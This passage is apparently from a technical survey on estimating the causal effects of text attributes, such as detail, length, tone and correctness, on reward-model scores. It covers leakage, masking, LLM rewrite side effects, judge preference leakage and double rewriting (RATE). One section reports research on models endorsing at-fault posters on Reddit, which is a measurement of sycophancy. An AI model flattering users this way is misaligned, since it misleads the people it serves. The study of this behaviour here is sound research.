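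When the treatment is an attribute of the text, such as how detailed an answer is, an embedding of the text will usually capture it along with topic, tone and length. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows how quickly this leakage destroys overlap, the condition that otherwise similar texts occur both with and without the attribute.

Let p be the probability that a text has the attribute, given its representation b (an embedding, for example). The best possible guess is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The average of this over all texts is R_b, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For any margin α between 0 and 0.5, Neubrander and colleagues prove that

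share of texts with p between α and 1 − α ≤ R_b / α

If the best classifier has an error rate of 0.02, it makes an average of 20 mistakes per 1,000 answers. With a margin of 0.1, the comparable answers are those with p between 0.1 and 0.9. Each contributes at least 0.1 expected mistakes, so there can be at most 20 / 0.1 = 200 of them, or 20%. For the other 80% or more, whether the attribute is present can be predicted from the representation with more than 90% probability. If the error rate fell to 0.001, at most 1% would be comparable.

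Researchers can't observe R_b directly, but any classifier's error on held-out texts gives an estimated upper limit. A low error is a warning sign of poor overlap, but it doesn't by itself prove leakage. If almost all detailed answers are long, a classifier that uses only length will also make few mistakes. The data then lack the necessary comparisons, and changing the representation can't supply them.

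### Removing the treatment without removing the confounders

Neubrander and colleagues recommend masking (hiding) the words that define the treatment before building the representation. In their example, the treatment is positive sentiment, and the reviews are "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" Hiding "loved" and "hated" leaves the product category, which may affect both sentiment and sales. If the remaining text contains no more information about the treatment than the confounders do, masking provably preserves whatever overlap the confounders allow.

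Erasing everything that predicts the treatment also erases information about confounders, because they predict the treatment too. For example, if books get more positive reviews than films, the product category helps to predict sentiment. A procedure that erases everything that predicts sentiment would also erase the product category, which the researcher needs to adjust for.

Neubrander and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a true effect of 0.5. They described the documents by their mix of topics and compared masking with LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept from a representation. In this table, an extreme probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

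| Description of the text | Bias when weighting by treatment probability | Bias when modelling the outcome | Texts with extreme probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | – |
| All topics | 0.090 | 0.019 | 99.98% |
| All topics, after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Topics from masked text | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE produced nearly perfect overlap but exactly the same bias as no adjustment, so good overlap doesn't show that an adjustment worked. Adjusting for the full topic description worked much better with an outcome model than with weighting, partly because the simulated outcomes had the form that model assumed.

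In a harder test, they used real Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes and a small language model for the representation. Deleting words would have destroyed the context the model relies on, so they masked the words with blanks during training. With a yes-or-no outcome and weak confounding, masking cut the bias from 0.151 to 0.029. With strong confounding, it cut the bias from 0.235 to 0.100, which is still substantial.

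They then applied the method to 8,000 of the consumer complaints to test whether hedged language affects how promptly companies respond. The true effect is unknown. The naive estimate was a fall of 3.3 percentage points. With masking, the estimated fall was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Masking works best when a word list defines the treatment, as it does for hedging, but no such list exists for detail. In the rewritten bread answer, the details are the wire rack, the starch and the escaping steam, and deleting them would also remove most of the answer's content and length.

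Feng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation*, try an approach that needs no word list. They study pricing at the retailer JD.com, where adding a word such as "clearance" to a product title after a discount decision reveals the decision. While training a model to predict which products respond to discounts, they penalise its internal representation for predicting the discount. When they planted an artificial leak in a public dataset, the penalty raised a measure of ranking quality from −0.066 to 0.113, where random ranking scores about zero. Ordinary regularisation didn't help. The test used only one dataset and five random seeds, and the planted leak was still present at evaluation, so the scores aren't clean evidence of better causal estimates. Feng and colleagues also say the penalty may remove useful information along with the leak.

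### Steering a model and correcting for the side effects

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) combines text generation with this kind of correction. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as insults or Marxism.

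The researchers choose a feature and add it to the model's activations at 25 strengths while the model writes replies to a text. This gives near-counterfactuals, replies to the same text that are meant to differ mainly in the chosen feature. They then measure how strongly the feature shows up in each reply and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth.

The replies differ in other ways too. In one example, a speaker at a council meeting asks for a ban on leaf blowers. With no steering, the reply supports the ban. With the insult feature turned up slightly, the reply is still polite but expresses doubts about the ban. At a higher strength, it is openly insulting. A listener's reaction to the last reply would reflect both the insults and the opposition to the ban.

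Adjusting for an embedding of each reply should deal with such differences, but the embeddings predict the treatment almost perfectly, so overlap fails. Feldman and colleagues therefore residualise the embedding by predicting each dimension from the treatment and subtracting the prediction. With two treatment groups, this means subtracting each group's average from its embeddings. A simpler version drops the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, because it contained most of the information about the treatment.

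They tested the method on simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. With the raw embeddings, the average size of the bias was between 3.9 and 4.3, depending on the language model that wrote the replies. Residualising every dimension reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.6, and dropping the first component reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. Both adjustments therefore cut the error from about 80% of the true effect to roughly 20% to 30%. These figures exclude features that responded poorly to steering. For some of those, residualising every dimension failed completely, and the average bias for one language model was 379.

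The test is also easier for the method than real data would be, because Feldman and colleagues built the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings. Apart from the treatment itself, nothing that residualisation removed could directly affect the outcome. Suppose that steering towards insults also shortens the replies by 20 words on average. Residualisation subtracts group averages, which removes that difference from the embeddings, so the analysis can't adjust for it. If readers dislike short replies, the estimated effect of insults will include the effect of the shorter length. The simulation could not have revealed this problem, which is the same one Neubrander and colleagues found with LEACE.

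Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias in cases like this is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how far the two groups still differ in other attributes after adjustment and L measures how sensitive the outcome is to those attributes. If the 20-word difference remains, δ is not small.

### One language model in several roles

Most researchers who train reward models on rewrites don't adjust for embeddings. But they may use a language model to name the attributes, write the edits and supply the labels. If one model does all three, its biases can leak from one step into the next.

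Crome, the training method by Srivastava and colleagues, shows how closely these steps can be linked. Language models both name the qualities that matter for a question and rewrite the answers, and the label follows from the instruction. An "upgraded" answer counts as better than the original, and a "degraded" one as worse, subject to a verification step. (A baseline reward model then helps to select the pairs for training.)

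If the rewriter also adds hedges whenever it improves factuality, a reward model could learn to reward hedging. Srivastava and colleagues accept that some spurious attributes may change along with the target, and they add other training pairs to counter this. The hedging example is an inference from how the labels arise, and they did not measure it.

A researcher could instead ask a language model to judge which version is better, but the judge's own tastes can affect the verdict. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting "students" against each other.

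Their leakage score compares two judges. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two judges, each scoring its own student.

| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
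| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so any bias they share cancels out. GPT-4o and Llama could therefore both favor the same style and still have near-zero scores. Both pairs with large scores include Gemini, which would fit a difference in style preferences between Gemini and the other two.

Li and colleagues tested how judges score student models, not attribute rewrites, so the risk for rewrites is again an inference. It seems fairly safe, since a rewrite comes straight from the model while a student only imitates it, and Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges tend to favour their own text. If GPT-4o makes an answer more detailed and then prefers the result partly because of its phrasing, the researcher will credit the preference to detail. The bias was also strongest on subjective questions, so it may be a particular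 problem for attributes such as tone.

### Keeping the steps apart

To guard against a judge's bias, the models used for writing and judging should be unrelated, not just different. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family or if one was trained on the other's outputs, and found that the bias grew with the degree of relatedness. Developers often don't disclose what their models were trained on, so it helps to repeat the judgements with a judge from a different developer. If the two judges disagree, at least one is biased or unreliable, though agreement could still reflect a shared bias. Using two unrelated rewriters is a similar check on the writing step, because an effect that appears with both is unlikely to come from one rewriter's quirks.

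Held-out prompts address the leakage that arises when attributes are defined using the scores. A developer with 1,000 prompts could use 300 to choose the attributes and revise the rewriting instruction, then freeze both and measure the effect on the other 700. The split should be by prompt instead of by answer, because answers to the same question share much of their content. Egami and colleagues had to recruit new respondents when their labels failed, whereas a developer only has to collect more prompts and score more answers. But new prompts don't correct the rewriter's systematic errors. If it adds hedges on the first 300 prompts, it will add them on the other 700.

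Because of those habits, researchers need measures of the attributes that don't depend on the judge or the rewriter. A model that treats technical vocabulary as detail will write "gelatinised starch" when asked for detail, then judge the answer more detailed. A person who counts the distinct facts, reasons and quantities in both versions may disagree. The person should count without knowing which version is the rewrite or how either one scored, as in the procedure of Modarressi and colleagues. A program can easily count the words, list items and common hedges in every pair, which also gives a first indication of what else the rewriter changed.

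## What changes when a language model rewrites a text

A program that counts words, list items and hedges can show what else changed in any one pair. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) studied how large such changes usually are. They asked language models for thousands of rewrites, measured four attributes before and after each one, and compared the requested changes with the actual ones.

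They used formulas instead of a model's judgement, so that errors in the results would come from the rewriter and not from a judge:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs. It equals 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.
- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
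- Lexical diversity is higher in texts that repeat fewer words.
- Length is the number of words.

Each attribute is scored on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers the middle 95% of values in 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509 words.

The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three attributes and leave the fourth alone. For example, a goal could be to make a text longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary, with "slightly" or "much" added to the prompt for small or large changes. For the main results, the prompt also included an instruction not to change anything else, even if the rewrite sounded unnatural.

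### How to score a rewrite that misses

On these scales, a text is a point with four coordinates. A rewrite involves three such points: the start, the target that the request describes, and the result. Chang and colleagues call the distance between the last two the steering error:

steering error = ‖target − result‖

They then split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, where the rewriter did too much or too little of what the prompt asked for. Side effects are the error at right angles to that direction.

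miscalibration = (size of the error along the request) / ‖target − start‖

side effects = (size of the error at right angles to the request) / ‖result − start‖

In an example with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, a text starts at (0.3, 0.4). The prompt specifies a harder text with the same formality, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The rewriter returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). The error is (0.1, −0.3), and the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, as much as difficulty did, out of a total movement of √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.71.

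The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. It is 0 when the two changes point in the same direction, 0.71 at 45 degrees and 1 at a right angle.

### How far the rewrites drifted

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest open model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking each attribute's level at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the requested change. The typical rewrite therefore moved slightly further at right angles to the requested change than along it. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models that Chang and colleagues tested had similar problems. Larger models were better at changing the requested attributes by the right amount (miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version), but their side effects were hardly smaller.

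The figure of 0.718 includes changes to requested attributes in the wrong proportions, as well as changes to attributes that the prompt left out. Suppose a prompt asks for a text that is longer and more formal in equal measure, and the rewriter only makes it more formal. The change is at 45 degrees to the request, so the side-effect score is 0.71, although nothing changed that the prompt hadn't mentioned. With three requested attributes and one to leave alone, much of the score could come from uneven changes to the requested three.

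Requests that mention only one attribute give clearer evidence of whether a rewrite also changes others. When the prompt asked for a change in reading difficulty without mentioning formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make texts more formal as it made them harder. When the prompt asked for changes in both, the median steering error was 0.404 if they were meant to move in the same direction and 0.535 if they were meant to move in opposite directions, such as a harder but less formal text.

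### Entangled by definition or by habit

Some attributes are entangled by definition, as detail and length largely are. Correctness and content are too, because correcting a wrong fact has to change what the answer says. Other pairs are entangled only by habit, so a writer could change one without the other but usually doesn't.

Difficulty and formality are a case of habit, at least as Chang and colleagues measure them. The short bread answer has two sentences and 21 words. Replace the full stop between the sentences with a semicolon, and the average sentence length doubles from 10.5 words to 21. The Flesch-Kincaid grade rises by 0.39 × 10.5, or about four school years. The formality score stays exactly the same, because the words are the same. (Few people would find the new version four years harder, which shows how crude the formula is.)

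Attributes that vary together in human-written texts may not change together when a language model rewrites those texts. Chang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B by removing the part of each attribute that the source text and the instruction could explain, then measuring the correlations between what remained. Several pairs of attributes that were positively correlated in the source texts were negatively correlated in the remainders. They call this a small-scale investigation, but it suggests that the correlations in a preference dataset are a poor guide to what a rewriter will change by accident.

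Researchers can use better prompts, models or selection to reduce off-target changes that come from a model's habits. When two attributes are entangled by definition, they have to choose between estimating the total effect and estimating the effect at fixed length.

### Prompts, repeated attempts and training

Telling the model to change nothing else helped only a little. In tests of different prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, side-effect scores stayed close to the top of the scale. The instruction may also make the requested change harder, because a rewriter that follows it strictly has few ways left to change the target. When Chang and colleagues dropped the instruction and added concrete suggestions, such as combining short sentences, miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. They made both changes at once, so the suggestions may explain part of the drop.

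Best-of-N sampling works better. The model writes N versions, and a program keeps the one with the smallest steering error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404, lower than the much stronger GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one. Llama's side-effect score was 0.673. So the model can produce cleaner rewrites, but rarely does. The error also falls slowly as N grows. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so going from four attempts to 128 can't have brought it below about 0.25.

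For reward-model research, this kind of selection has two limits. It can only remove side effects that a program measures, so a rewrite could pass checks for length and formality and still contain a new compliment. It also changes the sample if researchers discard answers that have no clean enough rewrite. The remaining answers are easy to edit, and the attribute's effect may differ for the discarded ones.

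The third remedy was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for a smaller steering error. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on requests to change either difficulty or formality and tested it on 1,024 new requests of the same kind. Each request named one of the two attributes and the other should have stayed the same, so the side-effect score here directly measures off-target change. The table gives means.

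| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error made the model much better at changing the requested attribute, but side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's figure is misleadingly low because the model often left the text alone. A rewriter that returns the source text unchanged has no side effects and a miscalibration of exactly 1. The untrained model did this for 135 of the 1,024 requests, and it probably changed little in many of the others, since its average miscalibration was 0.986. The trained model stopped copying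 the source text and edited far more, with about the same share of sideways movement.

Checking rewrites only for off-target changes is therefore not enough, because a model that returns every text unchanged makes no off-target changes. The fourth row also shows this problem. Training against side effects alone nearly eliminated them, but the requested attribute ended up further from its target, on average, than if the model had left the text unchanged.

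Chang and colleagues also asked the model to change both attributes at once. Before training, side effects were worse for requests that went against the usual correlation (0.330) than for those that followed it (0.216). After training, the scores were 0.317 and 0.322, respectively. Chang and colleagues took the closing of this gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two attributes separately. But the gap closed mostly because side effects got worse for requests that followed the correlation.

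Individual rewrites show some separation between formality and reading difficulty. One prompt asked for a Reddit post to become more formal but easier to read. The untrained model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question", and its longer words added about seven grades to the reading level. The trained model also used long words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the post still became easier to read. The trained model made a news story informal by adding fillers such as "like" and "you know", which lengthened the sentences from 23 words to 33, and the story became nearly three grades harder to read.

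### Rewrites by models from 2026

The steerability study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no comparable test of single-attribute requests on 2026 models. The closest measurement is of general rewriting. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026. The three prompts were to improve the story, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while keeping the author's voice.

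Across the 2,700 rewrites, van Nuenen tracked 13 markers of style. With the first prompt, all 13 moved in the same direction for all three models. Some of the average changes were large:

| Marker | Change after "improve" |
|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Lexical diversity | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Dashes | +326% |

The prompt that only said "rewrite" had slightly larger effects than the one that said "improve", so the word "improve" didn't cause the changes. Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. The rise in emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such instructions are better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them.

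These prompts named no attribute, so the same changes may well occur when a prompt asks for more detail or a warmer tone. The rewrites used fewer words such as "because" and more abstract nouns. This is a problem for research on detail, because rewriting may remove explicit reasons, which many people would count as detail. The changes also depend on the starting text. Contractions became much rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, as if the models were moving both towards one style.

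Models from three different companies changed the same things in the same direction. Repeating an experiment with an unrelated rewriter is therefore a weaker safeguard against one rewriter's quirks, because an effect that appears with all three models could still come from a tendency they share. The choice of rewriter still matters, because GPT-5.4's average effect was less than half the size of the other two models'.

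Asking for very small edits may not prevent the drift. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models revise 86 student essays from 2021. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and in a more uniform direction. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, some about content, which may explain part of the shift, but the students had the same comments and changed their essays less.

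Most of these measurements concern style in stories, essays and news. Nobody has published a similar table for answers to users' questions, where developers would most want one.

### Which attributes go together in ordinary answers

Human ratings show which attributes tend to occur together before any rewriting. For the first two of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on several attributes. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of 37,120 answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models to write 21,362 answers and had at least three people rate each one. The third dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), records which answer people preferred overall. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

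| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In HelpSteer, ratings of correctness and helpfulness are strongly correlated (r = 0.8525). Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%. A rewriter that makes an answer "more helpful" without making it more correct would be making a change that these raters hardly ever saw.

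The table doesn't say how strongly correctness and verbosity go together, but it does set limits. If two attributes have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.943 and b = 0.06, the range for HelpSteer2 is −0.28 to 0.39, much narrower than the −0.29 to 0.72 for the first HelpSteer. Correct answers in HelpSteer2 can therefore be at most moderately more verbose than incorrect ones, and they may be less verbose. Noise in the ratings could hide a stronger relation, since raters agreed much less about verbosity than about correctness (0.55 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

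A weak correlation between correctness and length in the data helps with overlap, because there should be both terse correct answers and rambling incorrect ones. It doesn't guarantee that a rewrite will change only one of the two, because that also depends on the rewriter's habits.

### Length, detail, tone and correctness, pair by pair

**Length and detail.** HelpSteer defines verbosity as the amount of detail in an answer, and Wang and colleagues measured their models' verbosity by counting characters. Character count is a reasonable shorthand for detail, but using it makes length and detail identical by definition, so the measure can't separate them.

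**Length and tone.** Longer answers are often less flattering than shorter ones, though they need not be. *Reward Bias Substitution* analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. A language-model judge then assessed whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour. Answers that did were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0).

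Shorter answers tend to be more sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. This may be because explaining to people why they were wrong takes more words. Comparing short answers with long ones would therefore mix length with sycophancy. The data are observational, so they don't show that cutting an answer makes it more sycophantic.

The link between sycophancy and length also depends on how one measures sycophancy. Where the models' separate one-word verdict on a post cleared the poster, their written answers were only 15 characters shorter, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The two measures agreed on 72% of answers. A rewriter told to make an answer "less sycophantic" could reduce either one, and only one is clearly related to length.

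Hedging also links length and tone. Phrases such as "it depends on the loaf" make an answer longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that models write longer answers when they are uncertain. A rewriter that has to shorten an answer may therefore drop the hedges first and make it sound more confident. A length penalty can have a similar effect on a policy during training.

Wang and colleagues define a correct answer as one with all the pertinent facts and no errors, so shortening an answer can make it less correct without adding any false statements. For example, if "a hot loaf tears" is cut from the bread answer, the advice is still true, but the user no longer knows what goes wrong if they ignore it. If correctness means only the absence of errors, shortening an answer may instead make it more correct, because there are fewer chances to be wrong. Researchers who rewrite for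 correctness need to tell the rewriter which definition they mean.

A language model asked to change only a text's tone may also change its level of detail, though a careful editor could usually keep the two separate. When Chang and colleagues wanted a Reddit post to be more formal, the rewrite changed "she went to study to toronto after" to a sentence in which she moved there "after completing her high school education", which spelled out a detail the original had left implicit. Adding detail can also raise the formality score, because added facts tend to bring in nouns, such as "rack" and "starch", and the score rises with the share of nouns. In that case, some of the link between detail and tone comes from how formality is measured.

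**Detail and correctness.** Every new detail is a claim that can be wrong. If a rewriter adds three facts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 86%, so about one rewrite in seven would contain a new error. A reward model that penalizes errors would score those rewrites lower, and the measured effect of detail would be too small.

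The reverse request is easier to carry out. Changing "an hour" to "two hours" corrects a time without adding a detail or altering the tone, and it barely affects the length. The rest of the text could stay word for word the same, but the rewriter may polish it anyway.

**Tone and correctness.** A more confident tone can make a true statement false. For example, "a hot loaf may tear" can be true when "a hot loaf tears" is false. Abdulhai and colleagues print a more extreme case, in which a student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's premise but keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready.

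It is hard to say how common such changes are, partly because people disagree about what counts as one. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) instructed models to rewrite claims in other styles, including a more cautious tone, while preserving the meaning. Annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but they disagreed about which claims had changed.

Language models that check rewrites can miss these changes too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted a single change in how certain, frequent or precise a statement was, then asked four models whether the text still meant the same. When the surrounding prose also differed, the models wrongly approved the planted change 23 to 60 percentage points more often, even though the altered sentence was identical in both versions. Giving the models a short checklist of commitments to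 look for cut these errors by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the comparisons met the study's preset standards for coverage and controls, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who screens rewrites with a general question such as "is the meaning the same?", because the more a rewriter changes the style, the more easily a change in correctness gets through.

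## Tests with a known answer, and the method of rewriting twice

A language model that checks a rewrite can miss important changes, so some researchers compare rewrites with a reference version made another way, such as an edit by a person. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to make thousands of such edits to restaurant reviews.

### Human edits as the reference

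The collection began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Workers edited what a review conveyed about one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept everything else constant. Each edit had to make the aspect positive, make it negative or remove any opinion about it. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged how each text described each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority judgement matched the change the editor had been asked to make.

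With these pairs, we can compare how an edit changes a classifier's predictions with how it changes people's ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and it raised the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained to predict the stars, by 1.90. The same change to service raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predictions by 1.42. BERT was therefore about right on food but overestimated the effect of service.

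Human edits aren't true counterfactuals either. For one review, the edit meant to make the ambiance negative was "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the edit meant to remove any opinion about the ambiance was "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Raters gave the first text one star and the second five. The two were meant to differ only in ambiance, but they give opposite verdicts on the whole visit. Such cases are probably not the majority. Abraham and colleagues collected two separate edits for each of 176 combinations of review and goal, and most of these pairs got ratings within one star of each other.

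Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used the human edits to grade ChatGPT's. They asked ChatGPT to make the same changes and hold the other aspects fixed, then gave both versions to classifiers that predict the star rating. Suppose the human edit lowers the probability of five stars from 0.7 to 0.2, and ChatGPT's edit lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4. The estimated effects are −0.5 and −0.3, so ChatGPT's edit is off by 0.2. The error in the table combines these gaps over all five ratings, and zero would mean perfect agreement. Each figure is an average over 24 kinds of edit and five classifiers.

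| Source of the other version | Error with one version | Error with ten versions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| A similar existing review (best method) | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| A random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting a review with ChatGPT came much closer to the human edit than finding a similar existing review did. But averaging ten of ChatGPT's rewrites barely reduced the error, and averaging should have removed most of it if it were random. The error more likely comes from a consistent bias in ChatGPT's rewrites, or from a quirk of the one human edit they were compared with.

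The comparison can only detect changes that affect a predicted star rating. If ChatGPT made every review more formal and formality didn't affect the classifiers' predictions, ChatGPT's error would stay the same, even though the added formality might well change a reward model's scores.

Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from political tweets, in which GPT-4 wrote the reference edits. ChatGPT again did better than matching, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59 for the best matching method. This is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because language models wrote both the reference edits and the edits being tested. When GPT-4 had to rewrite one tweet as if a farmer had written it, it put the writer "out in the fields" and added the word "ma". If ChatGPT uses the same stereotypes, they will improve its score.

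### A reference built from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that a test against human edits measures how well a model imitates human editing. People and language models both tend to change as few words as possible, so they can agree without either being right about the causal effect.

They instead invent the process that produces the texts. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements for job applications. A set of equations determines how attributes such as gender influence others, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a statement from the resulting values, following a fixed outline and description of the person. To make the counterfactual, they change one value, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same outline and description. They turn off random sampling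 so that the two texts don't differ by chance.

Against this reference, the ranking reversed. Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method of finding a similar existing text. Using the edits to judge which of two changes had the larger effect on a prediction gave the right answer 49% of the time, about the same as chance. The best matching method was right 74% of the time.

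This result is weaker evidence against rewriting than it looks, because the two benchmarks measure different effects. In Toker and colleagues' invented world, changing an applicant's gender also changes the applicant's likely education. A rewriter that changes the gender and leaves the education alone has isolated gender, but the benchmark counts the unchanged education as an error. To score well, Gemini would have had to guess how strongly gender affects education without seeing the world's equations. The same choice arises with detail and length. A reference that lets length grow with detail measures the total effect of detail, which even a perfect rewrite at fixed length will miss.

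Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts on the personal statements. A prompt that named only the change gave an error of 0.59, and telling Gemini to hold all the other listed attributes fixed reduced it to 0.54. The added instruction helped slightly even though some of those attributes were supposed to change in this benchmark.

### Rewriting twice

For most answers to users' questions, researchers have neither a human edit nor a set of equations. Reber and colleagues therefore don't try to measure the rewriter's error. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), tries to make the error cancel. It has four steps:

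1. Label each answer as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites and compare them with each other.

The original answer supplies the content but drops out of the comparison. Call the original A, the first rewrite A′ and the second A″. The obvious method, with one rewrite, estimates the effect of the attribute as

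R(A) − R(A′) if A has the attribute

R(A′) − R(A) if A lacks it

Double rewriting replaces the original with the second rewrite:

R(A″) − R(A′) if A has the attribute

R(A′) − R(A″) if A lacks it

Averaging over the answers that started with the attribute gives the ATT, averaging over the others gives the ATU, and averaging over all of them gives the ATE.

One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a Reddit answer about solid-state drives, written as a run-on list that starts "Pros for ssd's". The reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.1339. GPT-4o then made it longer, but also turned it into a tidy list with standard capitalization, and the score rose to 0.1735. When GPT-4o shortened it again, it kept the tidy list, and the score fell only to 0.1633. The extra length seems to add 0.040 when the longer version is compared with the original, but it adds only 0.010 when compared with the second rewrite.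 The other 0.030 seems to come from the tidying.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the attributes of an answer into three groups. W is the target attribute. Z is everything a rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. V is everything it may change by accident, such as spelling, formatting or tone. (They use a Greek letter for V.) The proof then needs two assumptions:

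- The effects add up. The score is f(W, Z) + g(V), so a typo costs the same number of points in a detailed answer as in a plain one.
- Accidental changes don't depend on direction. Each rewrite replaces V with a random draw from the rewriter's own habits, and the habits are the same whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it.

Let ḡ be the average value of g(V) in the rewriter's output. For an answer that has the attribute, the expected scores are

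second rewrite: f(1, Z) + ḡ

first rewrite: f(0, Z) + ḡ

Subtracting gives f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), which is the true effect, because ḡ appears in both lines. With one rewrite, the original takes the place of the second rewrite and brings its own spelling and formatting with it. The result is

true effect + g(V in the original) − ḡ

The last two terms are the error, and they are zero only if the reward model scores the original's writing as highly as the rewriter's usual writing. Using more answers will not remove the error if the originals are consistently messier.

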